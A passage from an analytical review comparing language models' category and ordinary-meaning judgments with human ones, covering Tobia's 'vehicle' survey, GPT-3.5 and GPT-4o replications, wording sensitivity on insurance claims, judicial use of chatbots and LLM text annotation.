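The comparison is less informative than it looks. The human data include a typicality score for each item but no vectors, so the distances within a human category presumably also come from the models' vectors. The clustering method, k-means, tries to make these same distances as small as possible. For a given number of clusters, it will almost always have less distortion than categories that people made without seeing the vectors. Human categories of similar size, like the ten lists of 50 to 60 items in Rosch's norms, also have nearly the highest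 possible memory cost for their number. The clusters would therefore score better even if the vectors were random numbers. The result shows only that the models' clusters differ from the human categories, which the AMI of 0.55 had already shown.

Compression also did not predict ability. Across 13 instruction-tuned models, L did not correlate significantly with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (r = −0.20). Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, reach a different conclusion about compression. They find that language models can develop human-like categories through the same principle of efficiency that shapes people's categories, although some leading models end up with simpler systems. If that is right, efficiency and human-likeness are compatible, and it would be a mistake to make models less efficient in the hope of making their concepts more human.

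### Maps built from answers

Another way to compare concepts is to ask the model questions and build the vectors from its answers. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues did this in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (October 2025), using 77 open models and 128 everyday objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Each model answered 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" A program then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space so that those the model chose as similar were close together.

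The human map came from an earlier study in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then calculated the proportion of the variation in the human map that it explained. This procedure doesn't use the model's internal vectors, so it avoids the choice of layer and the problems with the cosine.

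Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people, even after the researchers controlled for size and design. Wider layers and a longer maximum input also predicted a better match. Larger models matched people better (r = 0.45 with the number of parameters), but size explained nothing further once the researchers included the other properties. Models trained on images as well as text matched people slightly worse after the same adjustment, though there were few of them. The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis with 213 words for emotions. These results are correlational, and models that differ in one property usually differ in several others.

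The result for instruction tuning is relevant to the earlier work with vectors, because most of the models that Shani and colleagues examined were base models, without instruction tuning. They had speculated that understanding and generating language may need different designs, since encoders matched people better than decoders. Instruction tuning improves the match without changing the design. However, Studdiford and colleagues could only see the models' answers, so tuning may bring a model's concepts closer to people's or just make the model better at answering the question. A base model that sometimes continues the text instead of choosing an object would produce a distorted map even if its concepts were like people's.

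High general ability did not guarantee a close match to people either. GPT-5.4, included as a strong closed model, matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests. FastText, a successor to Word2Vec with one fixed vector per word, did notably well for its size. Word2Vec also had some of the highest typicality correlations in the comparison by Shani and colleagues. Simple word vectors were therefore hard to beat on broad similarity between everyday things under two quite different methods, evidently because simple counts of which words occur together capture much of that similarity.

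Studdiford and colleagues also found that the models' placement of objects matched people's better for objects that people rate as more typical of their category, and worse for words with several meanings. The match was also better for furniture and containers than for animals and food. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that models and people agree less about less typical members of a category. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers don't report whether two groups of people would also agree less on the atypical objects, and because the objects are ordinary ones chosen for variety rather than because their category is disputed.

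## The word "vehicle": 25 objects and 2,835 human judges

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, he wrote, but he asked whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Hundreds of law articles have since discussed "no vehicles in the park". One of them includes a survey on 25 objects. Most of the objects are disputed, so the survey tests category boundaries better than the typicality norms do.

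### Why courts ask what a word ordinarily means

When a law doesn't define a word, American courts usually start from its ordinary meaning, roughly what the word would convey to ordinary people. One reason is fairness, since people can only follow rules they understand. In McBoyle v. United States (1931), the Supreme Court decided that a law on stolen motor vehicles did not cover a stolen airplane. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a criminal law should give people fair warning in language they will understand.

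Judges have traditionally relied on dictionaries and on their own sense of the language. More recently, some have searched corpora (large collections of text) to see how people use a word. Dictionaries and corpora can both give the wrong answer for "vehicle". A dictionary that defines it as a means of carrying or transporting something seems to include a baby carrier. In a corpus of recent news, the word nearly always refers to cars, which could suggest that an airplane isn't a vehicle.

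In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Tobia checked both methods against people's own judgments. Some participants answered questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" Others used a dictionary definition or corpus extracts for the invented word "ailac", so that they could not rely on what they already knew about vehicles.

### How people judged the 25 objects

Tobia asked 96 US judges, 232 law students and 201 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, about the 25 objects. About a third of each group received the plain question. The table shows the percentage of online workers who answered "yes". An object counts as clear if that percentage is above 90 or below 10.

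| Group | Objects, with the percentage who called each a vehicle |
|---|---|
| Clear members | truck 97, car 95, bus 95, vehicle 93, automobile 93, ambulance 93 |
| Disputed | golf cart 88, moped 82, helicopter 78, horse-drawn carriage 75, airplane 74, bicycle 67, broken-down truck serving as a war monument 66, electric wheelchair 51, canoe 45, skateboard 32, toy car 30, life raft 30, baby stroller 26, drone 19, roller skates 15, pogo stick 15 |
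| Clear non-members | zip line 10, baby carrier 8, crutches 5 |

Judges and law students gave much the same answers as the online workers, and all three groups split about evenly on the canoe, so legal training evidently doesn't settle such cases. About 5 percent of participants denied that a car, a bus or even "a vehicle" is a vehicle, which Tobia attributes partly to careless answers. A rate of 93 to 97 percent is therefore close to the highest one could expect.

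Later papers describe these percentages as the answers of 2,835 people, but that number comes from another of Tobia's experiments, which divided its participants among ten words and four methods, leaving about 70 people for each combination. Every percentage in the table is a whole number of 73rds (the wheelchair's 50.68 percent is 37 out of 73), so about 73 people must have answered. With 73 people, the margin of error for an object that divides them evenly is about 11 percentage points either way, so the survey can't show whether people accept wheelchairs more readily than canoes.

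Tobia also asked 82 other people to rate ten of the objects on whether each was "prototypically" a vehicle and whether it was "technically" one. The percentage of "yes" answers in the earlier group correlated at 0.99 with the "technically" ratings but only at 0.72 with the "prototypically" ratings. An airplane, for example, is an atypical vehicle, but most people accept it as one. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only ten objects, most of them clear members. Still, the difference between the two supports testing membership separately from typicality.

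### GPT-3.5's answers to the same question

In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) used Tobia's percentages to test GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wanted a distribution of answers because a single answer doesn't show how close the decision was. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51 percent for a bicycle and "no" 49 percent, its most likely answer is "yes", but a court would want to know that it was nearly a tie.

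Engel and McAdams therefore asked every question 100 times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. At 1, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 should answer "yes" about 70 times out of 100. They chose GPT-3.5 over the more accurate GPT-4 because they feared that GPT-4 would favour the majority answer too strongly and hide plausible minority answers. The whole project took 42,500 requests and cost about 50 dollars.

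The first test used Tobia's question, answered yes or no. GPT-3.5 classed eleven objects as vehicles all 100 times, including trucks, cars, bicycles and the war monument. It rejected the zip line, the baby carrier and the crutches every time. The article's text gives figures for three more objects, so results are available for 17 of the 25. The table shows the nine of these that are disputed.

| Disputed object | People, % yes | GPT-3.5, % yes | Difference in points |
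|---|---|---|---|
| golf cart | 88 | 100 | 12 |
| moped | 82 | 100 | 18 |
| helicopter | 78 | 100 | 22 |
| airplane | 74 | 100 | 26 |
| bicycle | 67 | 100 | 33 |
| truck as war monument | 66 | 100 | 34 |
| wheelchair | 51 | over 85 | over 34 |
| toy car | 30 | over 85 | over 54 |
| drone | 19 | over 85 | over 65 |

The average difference for these nine disputed objects is at least 33 points. For the eight clear objects with published figures, it is 6 points, and much of that comes from the few people who gave an unexpected answer. By chance, two groups of 73 people from the same population would differ by about 3 points on the clear objects and 6 on the disputed ones. GPT-3.5 was therefore fairly close to this human baseline on clear objects and far from it on disputed ones. Even if it had matched people perfectly on the other seven disputed objects, its average difference over all sixteen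 would be nearly 19 points.

GPT-3.5 accepted the object more often than people did in all nine cases where they differed. This may be partly because its cut-off for calling something a vehicle was lower than most people's. But a lower cut-off would not explain why it accepted bicycles and war monuments every time when a third of people rejected them. People's cut-offs vary much more than one model's repeated answers did.

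If only the majority answer for each object counted, GPT-3.5 would agree with people on 15 of the 17 objects, all but the toy car and the drone. This agreement is high even though the model failed to reproduce human disagreement about any of the nine disputed objects.

Tobia also tested two tools that courts already use, dictionaries and corpora. People who applied a dictionary definition to the invented word gave yes-rates that differed from ordinary judgments by an average of 21.7 points over the 25 objects. For people who used corpus extracts, the difference was 24.1 points. GPT-3.5's average difference over its 17 published objects is at least 20.6 points. The sets of objects differ, but simply asking this model seems to have been little better than using a dictionary.

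### Four ways of asking

Engel and McAdams then had GPT-3.5 define a vehicle before classifying the object, since reasoning in steps often improves a model's answers. The model gave dictionary-like definitions, such as a machine for transporting people or goods, and now accepted twelve objects every time. Defining the word first seems to have made its answers more certain. In Tobia's survey, too, people who worked from a dictionary definition accepted more objects than people who used their ordinary understanding.

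In their third prompt, Engel and McAdams told GPT-3.5 that 2,835 people had answered the question and asked what percentage had said "yes". Its estimates for a single object ranged from 0 to 100, so the averages for almost all objects ended up near the middle. They attributed this to language models' weakness with numbers. In the fourth prompt, they replaced the percentage with seven phrases, from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all".

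This worked much better. GPT-3.5's averages were close to people's for the objects that most people accept, but still clearly too high for disputed objects that most people reject, such as toy cars, drones and roller skates. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that the model tends to accept too much. The raw answers are public, so anyone could calculate the error for every object under all four prompts.

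The successful prompt also measures something different from the direct question. With the direct question, variation among GPT-3.5's own judgments serves as a proxy for variation among people, whereas with the seven phrases, every answer is already an estimate of how people are divided. A model could estimate this well and still make one-sided judgments itself, much as a polling expert can predict an election without sharing the voters' opinions. The good result therefore suggests that GPT-3.5 has some knowledge of where people draw the boundary of "vehicle", but it doesn't show that the model draws the boundary there itself.

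Engel and McAdams also chose the best of four prompts by comparing each with the known human answers. A court asking about a new word would have no survey answers to guide its choice of prompt. To test the method properly, a researcher would have to fix the prompt, then try it on words that weren't used to choose it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on a wider set of legal interpretation questions and found a less encouraging result, at best a moderate correlation.

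### Simulated participants

Kruse (2025), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, had GPT-4o simulate the people who took the survey. He started with ten characteristics that might influence judgments about vehicles, such as age, education and whether a person owns a vehicle. He estimated how they are distributed among Mechanical Turk workers and generated 2,835 imaginary participants to match.

He then put similar participants into groups of 25 and described each group to the model by its most common characteristics. For each group and object, GPT-4o chose one of seven phrases to predict how many members would say "yes". Kruse repeated this 50 times and averaged the results. The prompt also included a hint that online survey participants vary in how carefully they answer.

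Kruse found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and human distributions, and the journal version, published in May 2026 (Kruse, 2026), reports the same result. He writes that the two sets of percentages are close for nearly all objects. His paper shows them only in a chart without numbers, so readers can't calculate the exact errors for clear and disputed objects.

In the simulation, GPT-4o estimated percentages for about 113 groups rather than answering as individual participants, and describing each group by its most common characteristics removes much of the variation within it. Kruse also doesn't report how GPT-4o does with the simpler prompt that Engel and McAdams used, or without the demographic details, so the better result could come from the newer model, the hint about careless participants or the simulation.

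### What the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can show

Engel and McAdams and Kruse all relied on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two lists of numbers. Here each list contains 25 percentages, one for each object. For any percentage *x*, let F₁(*x*) be the proportion of objects with a human yes-rate of at most *x*, and F₂(*x*) the same proportion for the model. The test looks for the largest gap between the two:

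D = max |F₁(*x*) − F₂(*x*)|.

At *x* = 99 percent, all 25 objects have a human yes-rate of *x* or less, but only 14 have a GPT-3.5 yes-rate that low on the direct question, because the model accepted the other 11 every time. The gap between the two proportions is 11/25, or 0.44.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both lists were random draws from the same population. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability is below 0.05. For two lists of *n* numbers with no ties, the probability that D is at least *k*/*n* is

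2 × [C(2*n*, *n* − *k*) − C(2*n*, *n* − 2*k*) + C(2*n*, *n* − 3*k*) − …] / C(2*n*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With *n* = 25 and *k* = 4, this gives 0.915, exactly the p-value that Kruse reports, so his largest gap must have been 4/25. The p-values that Engel and McAdams report fit the formula too, apart from small differences that ties would explain.

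| Method | Model | Reported p-value | Largest gap implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0054 | 12/25 |
| definition first | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0018 | 13/25 |
| estimated percentage | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0019 | 13/25 |
| estimate in seven phrases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2798 | 7/25 |
| simulated groups | GPT-4o | 0.915 | 4/25 |

A high p-value may only mean that the test had too little data to detect a difference, so it is not evidence that two distributions are the same. With 25 objects, the gap must reach 10/25 to be significant. Engel and McAdams say that their result does not prove sameness. Kruse also describes the test correctly, but then concludes that language models could be functionally equivalent to surveys, which is much more than the test can support. Repeating the questions more often would not help, because the sample size in this test is the number of objects.

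A model could match people exactly on 18 objects but always call the other seven vehicles: the skateboard, toy car, life raft, stroller, drone, roller skates and pogo stick. On average, 24 percent of people call these seven vehicles, so the model would be off by 76 percentage points. The largest gap measured by the test would still be only 7/25, with a p-value of about 0.28, the same as for Engel and McAdams's best prompt. The test would therefore find no significant difference between the model and people.

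The test also doesn't depend on which percentage belongs to which object. If a model gave crutches the truck's 97 percent and trucks the crutches' 5 percent, and reversed the rest of the list in the same way, the two distributions would be identical. D would be 0 and the p-value 1, although the model's average error would be about 60 points. The published charts show that neither model did anything like this, but the p-values alone could not have ruled it out.

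The test can also be too strict, because it ignores the size of differences. No object had a human yes-rate above 97 percent, so GPT-3.5's eleven perfect scores alone produce a gap of 11/25 and a p-value of about 0.015. Five of those eleven objects are clear members such as cars and buses, where the model differed from people by 7 points or less. A model that never makes careless mistakes on such objects scores as less human, a problem that Kruse's hint about careless participants would help avoid.

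A more informative test would compare the two percentages for each object and report the average error separately for clear and disputed objects. To show that a model is as good as a survey, a researcher would also have to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, say 5 points, and check that the data rule out anything larger. Tobia's survey is too small for that, because with 73 respondents the human percentages for evenly disputed objects are uncertain by more than 5 points.

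### Whether the models had seen the survey

Tobia published his results in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2020, so they could have been in the training text of both models, but GPT-3.5 probably had not memorised the percentages. When Engel and McAdams asked for them directly and mentioned the 2,835 participants, its estimates were scattered over the whole scale. Tobia presents the percentages for individual objects in charts, which are harder to learn from text than a printed list.

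Kruse concedes he can't rule out contamination for GPT-4o, but gives two reasons to think it doesn't explain his result. He argues that if the model had memorized the published averages, Engel and McAdams should have got a closer match than he did, because they asked for those averages directly. He also points out that GPT-4o could not have been trained on individual participants' answers and characteristics, because they are unpublished.

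Neither reason is strong. Engel and McAdams used an older model, so their weaker result is little evidence of what GPT-4o had memorised. The simulation also didn't need individual answers. GPT-4o was estimating percentages for groups, and if it had memorised the overall percentages, it could have used them for every group. Running both prompts on the same model would show whether the simulation adds anything.

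Hart mentioned bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes, among other objects, and writers have discussed his example for more than sixty years. A model may therefore have learned these standard examples without having seen any survey, just as it may have learned about robins and penguins from textbooks.

The problem is worse for newer models because Engel and McAdams printed the exact percentages for all 25 objects in 2024 and put the data online. A good match from a 2026 model would therefore be hard to interpret. Tobia's larger experiment partly solves this because it covers nine other words, including "furniture", "clothing" and "weapon", with 25 items each. The safest test would survey people about new objects and record the model's answers before the human answers are published.

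### Word vectors from dated text

The linguist Stefan Gries objects to using language models for this purpose, partly because their answers are hard to replicate. In *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, Gries (2026) proposes word vectors instead, since anyone can keep a fixed set and get the same result every time. Courts also often need to know what a word meant when a law was passed, and researchers can build vectors from text of that period. Gries demonstrates the method with vectors from a 2014 crawl of the web and others from American English of the 1950s, the decade of Hart's example.

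Gries, Slocum and Tobia (2024), in *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning*, explain why it isn't enough to look at which words occur near "vehicle". In recent news text, "electric" is the word most strongly associated with "vehicle", although the typical vehicle is not electric. Writers mention the exceptions and leave out what readers take for granted, such as "A sparrow is a bird".

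Their alternative begins with a list of features that a vehicle might have, such as wheels, an engine, a steering wheel, or the ability to carry people or goods. It weights each feature by its cue validity, which measures how strongly the feature indicates the category. In their example, all of 100 birds have beaks, as do 2 of 100 other animals, so the probability that something with a beak is a bird is 100/102, or 98 percent. A second version multiplies this probability by the proportion of all the animals that have the feature, here 102/200, which gives 50 percent. This version favours features that are common as well as reliable.

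Word vectors let researchers estimate such weights from how similar words are, without classifying hundreds of examples by hand. Because the method works with features, it can also handle objects that did not exist when the text was written. Gries and colleagues use it to ask how far a Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter that came out in 2001, would have counted as a vehicle in the 1950s.

The method avoids contamination by Tobia's survey, since both sets of vectors come from text written before 2020. But only 322 of the 11,935 texts in the 1950s corpus contain the word "vehicle", and rarer words must appear in even fewer. The method also measures how prototypical an object is, whereas the yes-or-no answers of Tobia's participants followed the "technically" ratings much more closely than the "prototypically" ones. A court would still have to decide the lowest score at which an object counts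 as a vehicle.

### From the word to the rule

Tobia's participants considered the word "vehicle" without any mention of a park. When Engel and McAdams added the park rule to their best prompt, GPT-3.5 became more cautious about almost every object, although the difference from the neutral prompt was not quite significant (p = 0.0754). Without a survey that mentions the rule, nobody can say whether people would change their answers in the same way.

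Tobia expects the wording of a rule to matter. He suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" might reasonably cover bicycles, while one on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" might cover only typical vehicles. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, add that readers also consider what harm a rule is meant to prevent, which makes it even less likely that a park sign bans strollers. Even if models could predict people's answers very accurately, they object to judges using them, because interpreting a law involves value judgments that a court can't settle with a poll.

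Tobia calculated his error rates with three cut-offs for how many people must agree that an object is a vehicle, and took no position on which is right. If more than half must agree, 14 of the 25 objects qualify, including the wheelchair by a single vote. At 75 percent, ten qualify, and the bicycle and the airplane are among those excluded. At 90 percent, only the six clear members remain.

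## Disputed words in insurance contracts

Some judges now ask chatbots about borderline cases. In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co. (2024), a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline for a family whose daughter was later injured on it. The family sued him, and he sought coverage from his insurer under a policy that covered claims arising from his "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and another chatbot what the word ordinarily means and whether installing the trampoline was landscaping. Both said it was. He described this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome, so the answers did not decide the case.

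Newsom reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from a wide range of text, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. A second case that year, United States v. Deleon, depended on whether people threatened with a gun had been "physically restrained", and Newsom asked chatbots what that phrase ordinarily means. He was more cautious in that case, describing the models as an aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

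If Newsom's argument is right, a model trained on enough text will judge such cases as ordinary people do. A group at Georgetown University tested this in *Prompting from the bench*, a paper first released in October 2025 as *Not ready for the bench*.

### One claim in nine wordings

The group used 138 short stories about insurance claims, based on 46 real policy scenarios. In one, a minor accident damages the satellite navigation system in Steve's car, and his policy covers "car accessories". The human answers came from a 2023 study by Brandon Waldon and three co-authors. More than 1,300 American native speakers of English judged whether claims were covered, answering yes, no or "can't decide", and each claim received about 30 answers.

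The 15 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because the researchers wanted to test the idea that a large amount of text is enough. They took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. When they checked 1,242 replies from one Llama model by hand, the first word matched the full reply in 1,217.

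To test stability, the group asked about every claim in nine ways. In one claim, Belinda's home insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water from "an internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance". She fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. The table shows how someone who thinks she isn't covered would have to answer each of the nine questions. The last column gives the percentage of cases, across all 15 models and all 138 claims, in which a wording produced the opposite of the answer that the same model gave to most of the nine.

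| Question | Answer that means "not covered" | Opposite of the model's majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Belinda covered, yes or no? | no | 9% |
| Is Belinda covered, no or yes? | no | 13% |
| Is Belinda not covered? | yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that she is covered? | no | 24% |
| A. not covered, or B. covered? | A | 24% |
| A. covered, or B. not covered? | B | 39% |
| Do you disagree that she is not covered? | no | 44% |
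| Do you agree that she is not covered? | yes | 50% |
| Do you disagree that she is covered? | yes | 61% |

The answers to all nine wordings agreed in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. Agreement across nine wordings is a severe test, since a model that answered each wording correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would give nine matching answers on only 39 percent of claims. GPT-4 gave the same judgment in at least seven wordings for 125 of the 138 claims. Its probabilities differed most from those for the plain question when it had to disagree with a negative statement, which people also find confusing. When the four most troublesome wordings were excluded, it gave the same judgment in all the others for 92 claims.

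The smallest models had the more basic problem of hardly responding to the claims. A model that said "yes" to every yes-or-no question and always chose the same letter would be counted as answering "covered" in five wordings and "not covered" in four, whatever the claim. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, with about a billion parameters, split five to four on 129 of the 138 claims, so it was probably doing something close to this. Its instability is therefore weak evidence about its concept of an "internal source".

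Nobody tested the nine wordings on people, so these figures have no human baseline. The Princeton students in the 1978 study changed up to 22 percent of their answers on borderline items even when they were asked the same questions again. But a person who is sure that Belinda isn't covered would not change their answer because "no" came before "yes" in the question.

### Leading questions

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, deliberately reworded Newsom's two questions to get the opposite answers from chatbots. Extremely subtle changes, which a judge might make without noticing, were enough to reverse the answers. Because the researchers were looking for wordings that would do this, the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not how often rewording reverses an answer by accident. This matters in court because each side has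 a reason to try prompts until one gives the answer it wants.

*Prompting from the bench* describes experiments by Jonathan Choi that come closer to measuring the effect of rewording a question without changing its meaning. He had Claude 3.5 paraphrase each of five contract disputes 2,000 times and found that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing. But some paraphrases changed the text substantially, so the correct answer may have changed too. The nine Georgetown wordings avoid this problem because they are all versions of the same question.

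Newer models seem to be more stable. In a 2026 follow-up with new human answers, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that rewording the questions had relatively little effect on GPT-5's judgments when it reasoned before answering, but those judgments still did not match people's well. The instability may largely disappear as models improve, but the mismatch with people may need another explanation.

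### How well the answers matched people's

For the second measure, the researchers scored each claim by subtracting the model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered". They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the percentage of people who answered "covered", and used the line to predict which answer most people gave. R² is the share of the variation in the human percentages that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. The table gives the result for each model's best wording.

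| Model | "Covered" answers to the plain question, of 138 | Best R² | Correct predictions of the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 59 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Llama, 70 billion, base model | 28 | 0.25 | 69% |
| Ministral, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 75 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 0 | 0.20 | 67% |
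| OLMo 2, 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 53 | 0.18 | 64% |
| always answering "covered" | 138 | – | 61% |

The human majority favoured coverage for 84 claims. The table overstates how well the models match people, because the researchers chose the best wording after seeing the results and used the human answers to help set the cut-off for the predictions. With one of the other wordings, the large instruction-tuned Llama model's answers correlated negatively with people's.

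An R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. The study doesn't report how well two groups of people would agree, but we can make a rough estimate. If the true percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, chance differences between two groups of 30 people would limit R² to about 0.88. If they clustered around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, the limit would be about 0.72. GPT-4's R² is below both limits, though not very far below the lower one.

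The line fitted to GPT-4's answers also shows that the model was slightly stricter than people about insurance claims. Where people were evenly divided, GPT-4 leaned towards "not covered". The line predicts that about 83 percent of people agreed when the model was certain that a claim was covered, and that about 31 percent still thought a claim was covered when the model was certain that it was not. GPT-3.5 had been similarly one-sided about vehicles, but in the other direction, accepting too many.

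On Belinda's claim, by contrast, GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability of roughly 90 percent, but only 17 percent of people agreed. The wording of the question may partly explain the gap. The prompt told the model to consider "just how 'internal source' would be understood by ordinary speakers", and a bathtub is certainly a source inside the house. Participants in the 2023 study saw no such instruction. Their form asked whether the claim was covered under the policy, and many may have noticed that paint isn't water. Every prompt in the Georgetown study directed the model to one term in this way, so some of the mismatch between models and people could come from asking them different questions.

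### The case for asking models

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2024) argued that language models can work out what contract terms ordinarily mean and show how ambiguous they are. On this view, an imperfect model can still be useful to a court if it is harder to misuse than the dictionaries and intuition that judges already use.

Eric Martínez (2025) provided data supporting the same side in *Traditional and Computational Canons*. He asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and language models the questions from past American cases that had depended on ordinary meaning. *Prompting from the bench* reports that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of the items. Martínez concluded that models can follow the public's consensus at least as well as courts do.

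The two sides therefore have similar numbers for GPT-4 and disagree mainly about what to compare them with. The Georgetown group regards an error on one claim in six as disqualifying, particularly when a model gives no reliable sign of which answers are wrong. Martínez compares the model with judges, who also misjudge what the public thinks. A third possible comparison is a single member of the public. If the percentages on the 138 claims were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a randomly chosen person would agree with the majority 75 percent of the time. GPT-4 did better, at 83 percent, but with a cut-off fitted to the human answers. A judge who would otherwise rely on one person's intuition might reasonably consult such a model, though a survey of 30 people would be more informative.

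In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that no experiment can show that a model's interpretation is correct, because there is no accessible ground truth about legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman respond in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) with an experiment that has a ground truth. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and the models 88 percent.

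The models' predictions also depended on the contract's text, not only on standard terms. When Arbel and Hoffman changed other parts of a contract, the predictions changed accordingly, and withholding the contract made them less accurate. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about such deals and one third to the specific text. The models were almost always right when the terms were commercially normal, but only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

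This is good evidence that models can infer what the parties to a contract wanted, but it doesn't answer the Georgetown group's objection. A model that is right 88 percent of the time when laypeople are right half the time isn't reading like an ordinary person. It could reconstruct contracts well and still draw the boundary of "landscaping" where most people would not.

### Claims that divided people

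*Prompting from the bench* doesn't report whether the models did worse on claims that divided people, though anyone could check this with its public data. Martínez's results come closest to an answer. GPT-4 agreed with laypeople on 78 percent of all his items and 83 percent of those with a clear majority, so it must have done worse on the rest. Its rate on the remaining items would be 68 percent if two thirds of all items had a clear majority, and 58 percent if four fifths did.

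We would expect a decline even from a perfect model, because the majority answer is partly chance when people are almost evenly split. The 83 percent is more surprising. It means that GPT-4 disagreed with most people on about one in six items where people largely agreed, and Belinda's claim shows that such errors can be extreme. For these legal questions, then, the model differs from people even outside the disputed cases, whereas in the vehicle results GPT-3.5 came close to people's answers on the clear objects. "Is a bus a vehicle?" is about one familiar object, while an insurance claim requires a reader to combine a definition, a story and several conditions, any of which can decide the answer.

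A model that matched people would also have to recognise which claims they disagree about. The 2023 study found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, predicted more consensus than there was, although showing it a few worked examples reduced the error. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found something similar on 25 questions about what is reasonable, such as one about detaining immigrants. The models' typical answers were often within the range of human judgments but varied less than people's.

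*LegalBench*, a collection of legal tests for language models, tests this ability directly with the same kind of insurance question. According to *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of language models, its version has 138 items and three possible answers: yes, no and "it's ambiguous". The correct answer is "ambiguous" when the people who judged a claim disagreed strongly. A model gets no credit for giving the majority answer on such a claim, so its score on the ambiguous items alone would show whether it can tell a disputed case from a clear one.

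## Texts on which human coders disagree

Social scientists often need to sort thousands of speeches, news articles or survey answers into categories. Traditionally, people called coders have read the texts and applied a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules. Coders disagree, so researchers usually have several of them label the same texts and report how well the labels match. Language models now do much of this work, and researchers can use the agreement between coders as a baseline for judging how well a model agrees with a coder.

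Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made this comparison for 14 published political science studies. They drew 100 random texts from each study and turned every task into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a UN speech presents climate change as a security threat. Thirteen models answered the questions, from Mistral 7B, a small 2024 model, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers, all Harvard doctoral students, labelled the same 1,400 texts using the same codebooks, without discussing difficult cases.

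Few of the original studies had published their codebooks, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft new ones from the articles and then corrected the drafts. Some of the disputes come from gaps in these rules. The codebook for climate security assigns "yes" to speeches that mention security, conflict or instability. It lists threats to a country's existence from rising seas as a tricky case but gives no label for them, and the coders disagreed about a speech warning that climate change threatens the survival of the Maldives. They also disagreed about whether an MP's compliments to a colleague are emotive rhetoric, and whether cutting the fee for registering a business is fiscal policy. As with bookends, the disagreement is about whether the category covers the case, not about the facts.

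### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two coders label 100 texts and each says "yes" to 20. They both say "yes" to 10 texts and both say "no" to 70, so they agree on 80 percent. But two coders who said "yes" to a random 20 percent of texts would agree on 0.2² + 0.8², or 68 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieve:

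κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Here the coders agreed on 80 percent of the texts and chance agreement was 68 percent, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If both coders had said "yes" to half the texts, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

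Nakamura and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement among any number of coders. The correction makes a large difference in their data. Pairs of coders agreed on 88 percent of texts about fiscal policy and 90 percent of texts about commercial diplomacy, but alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy and only 0.37 for commercial diplomacy, where coders rarely answered "yes". Alpha was lowest for emotive rhetoric, where pairs of coders agreed on 53 percent of texts and alpha was −0.02, no better than chance.

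The researchers divided the studies into seven where the coders' alpha was above 0.4 and seven where it was below. In the first group, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. In the second, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. By this measure, most models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

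### Leaving one coder out

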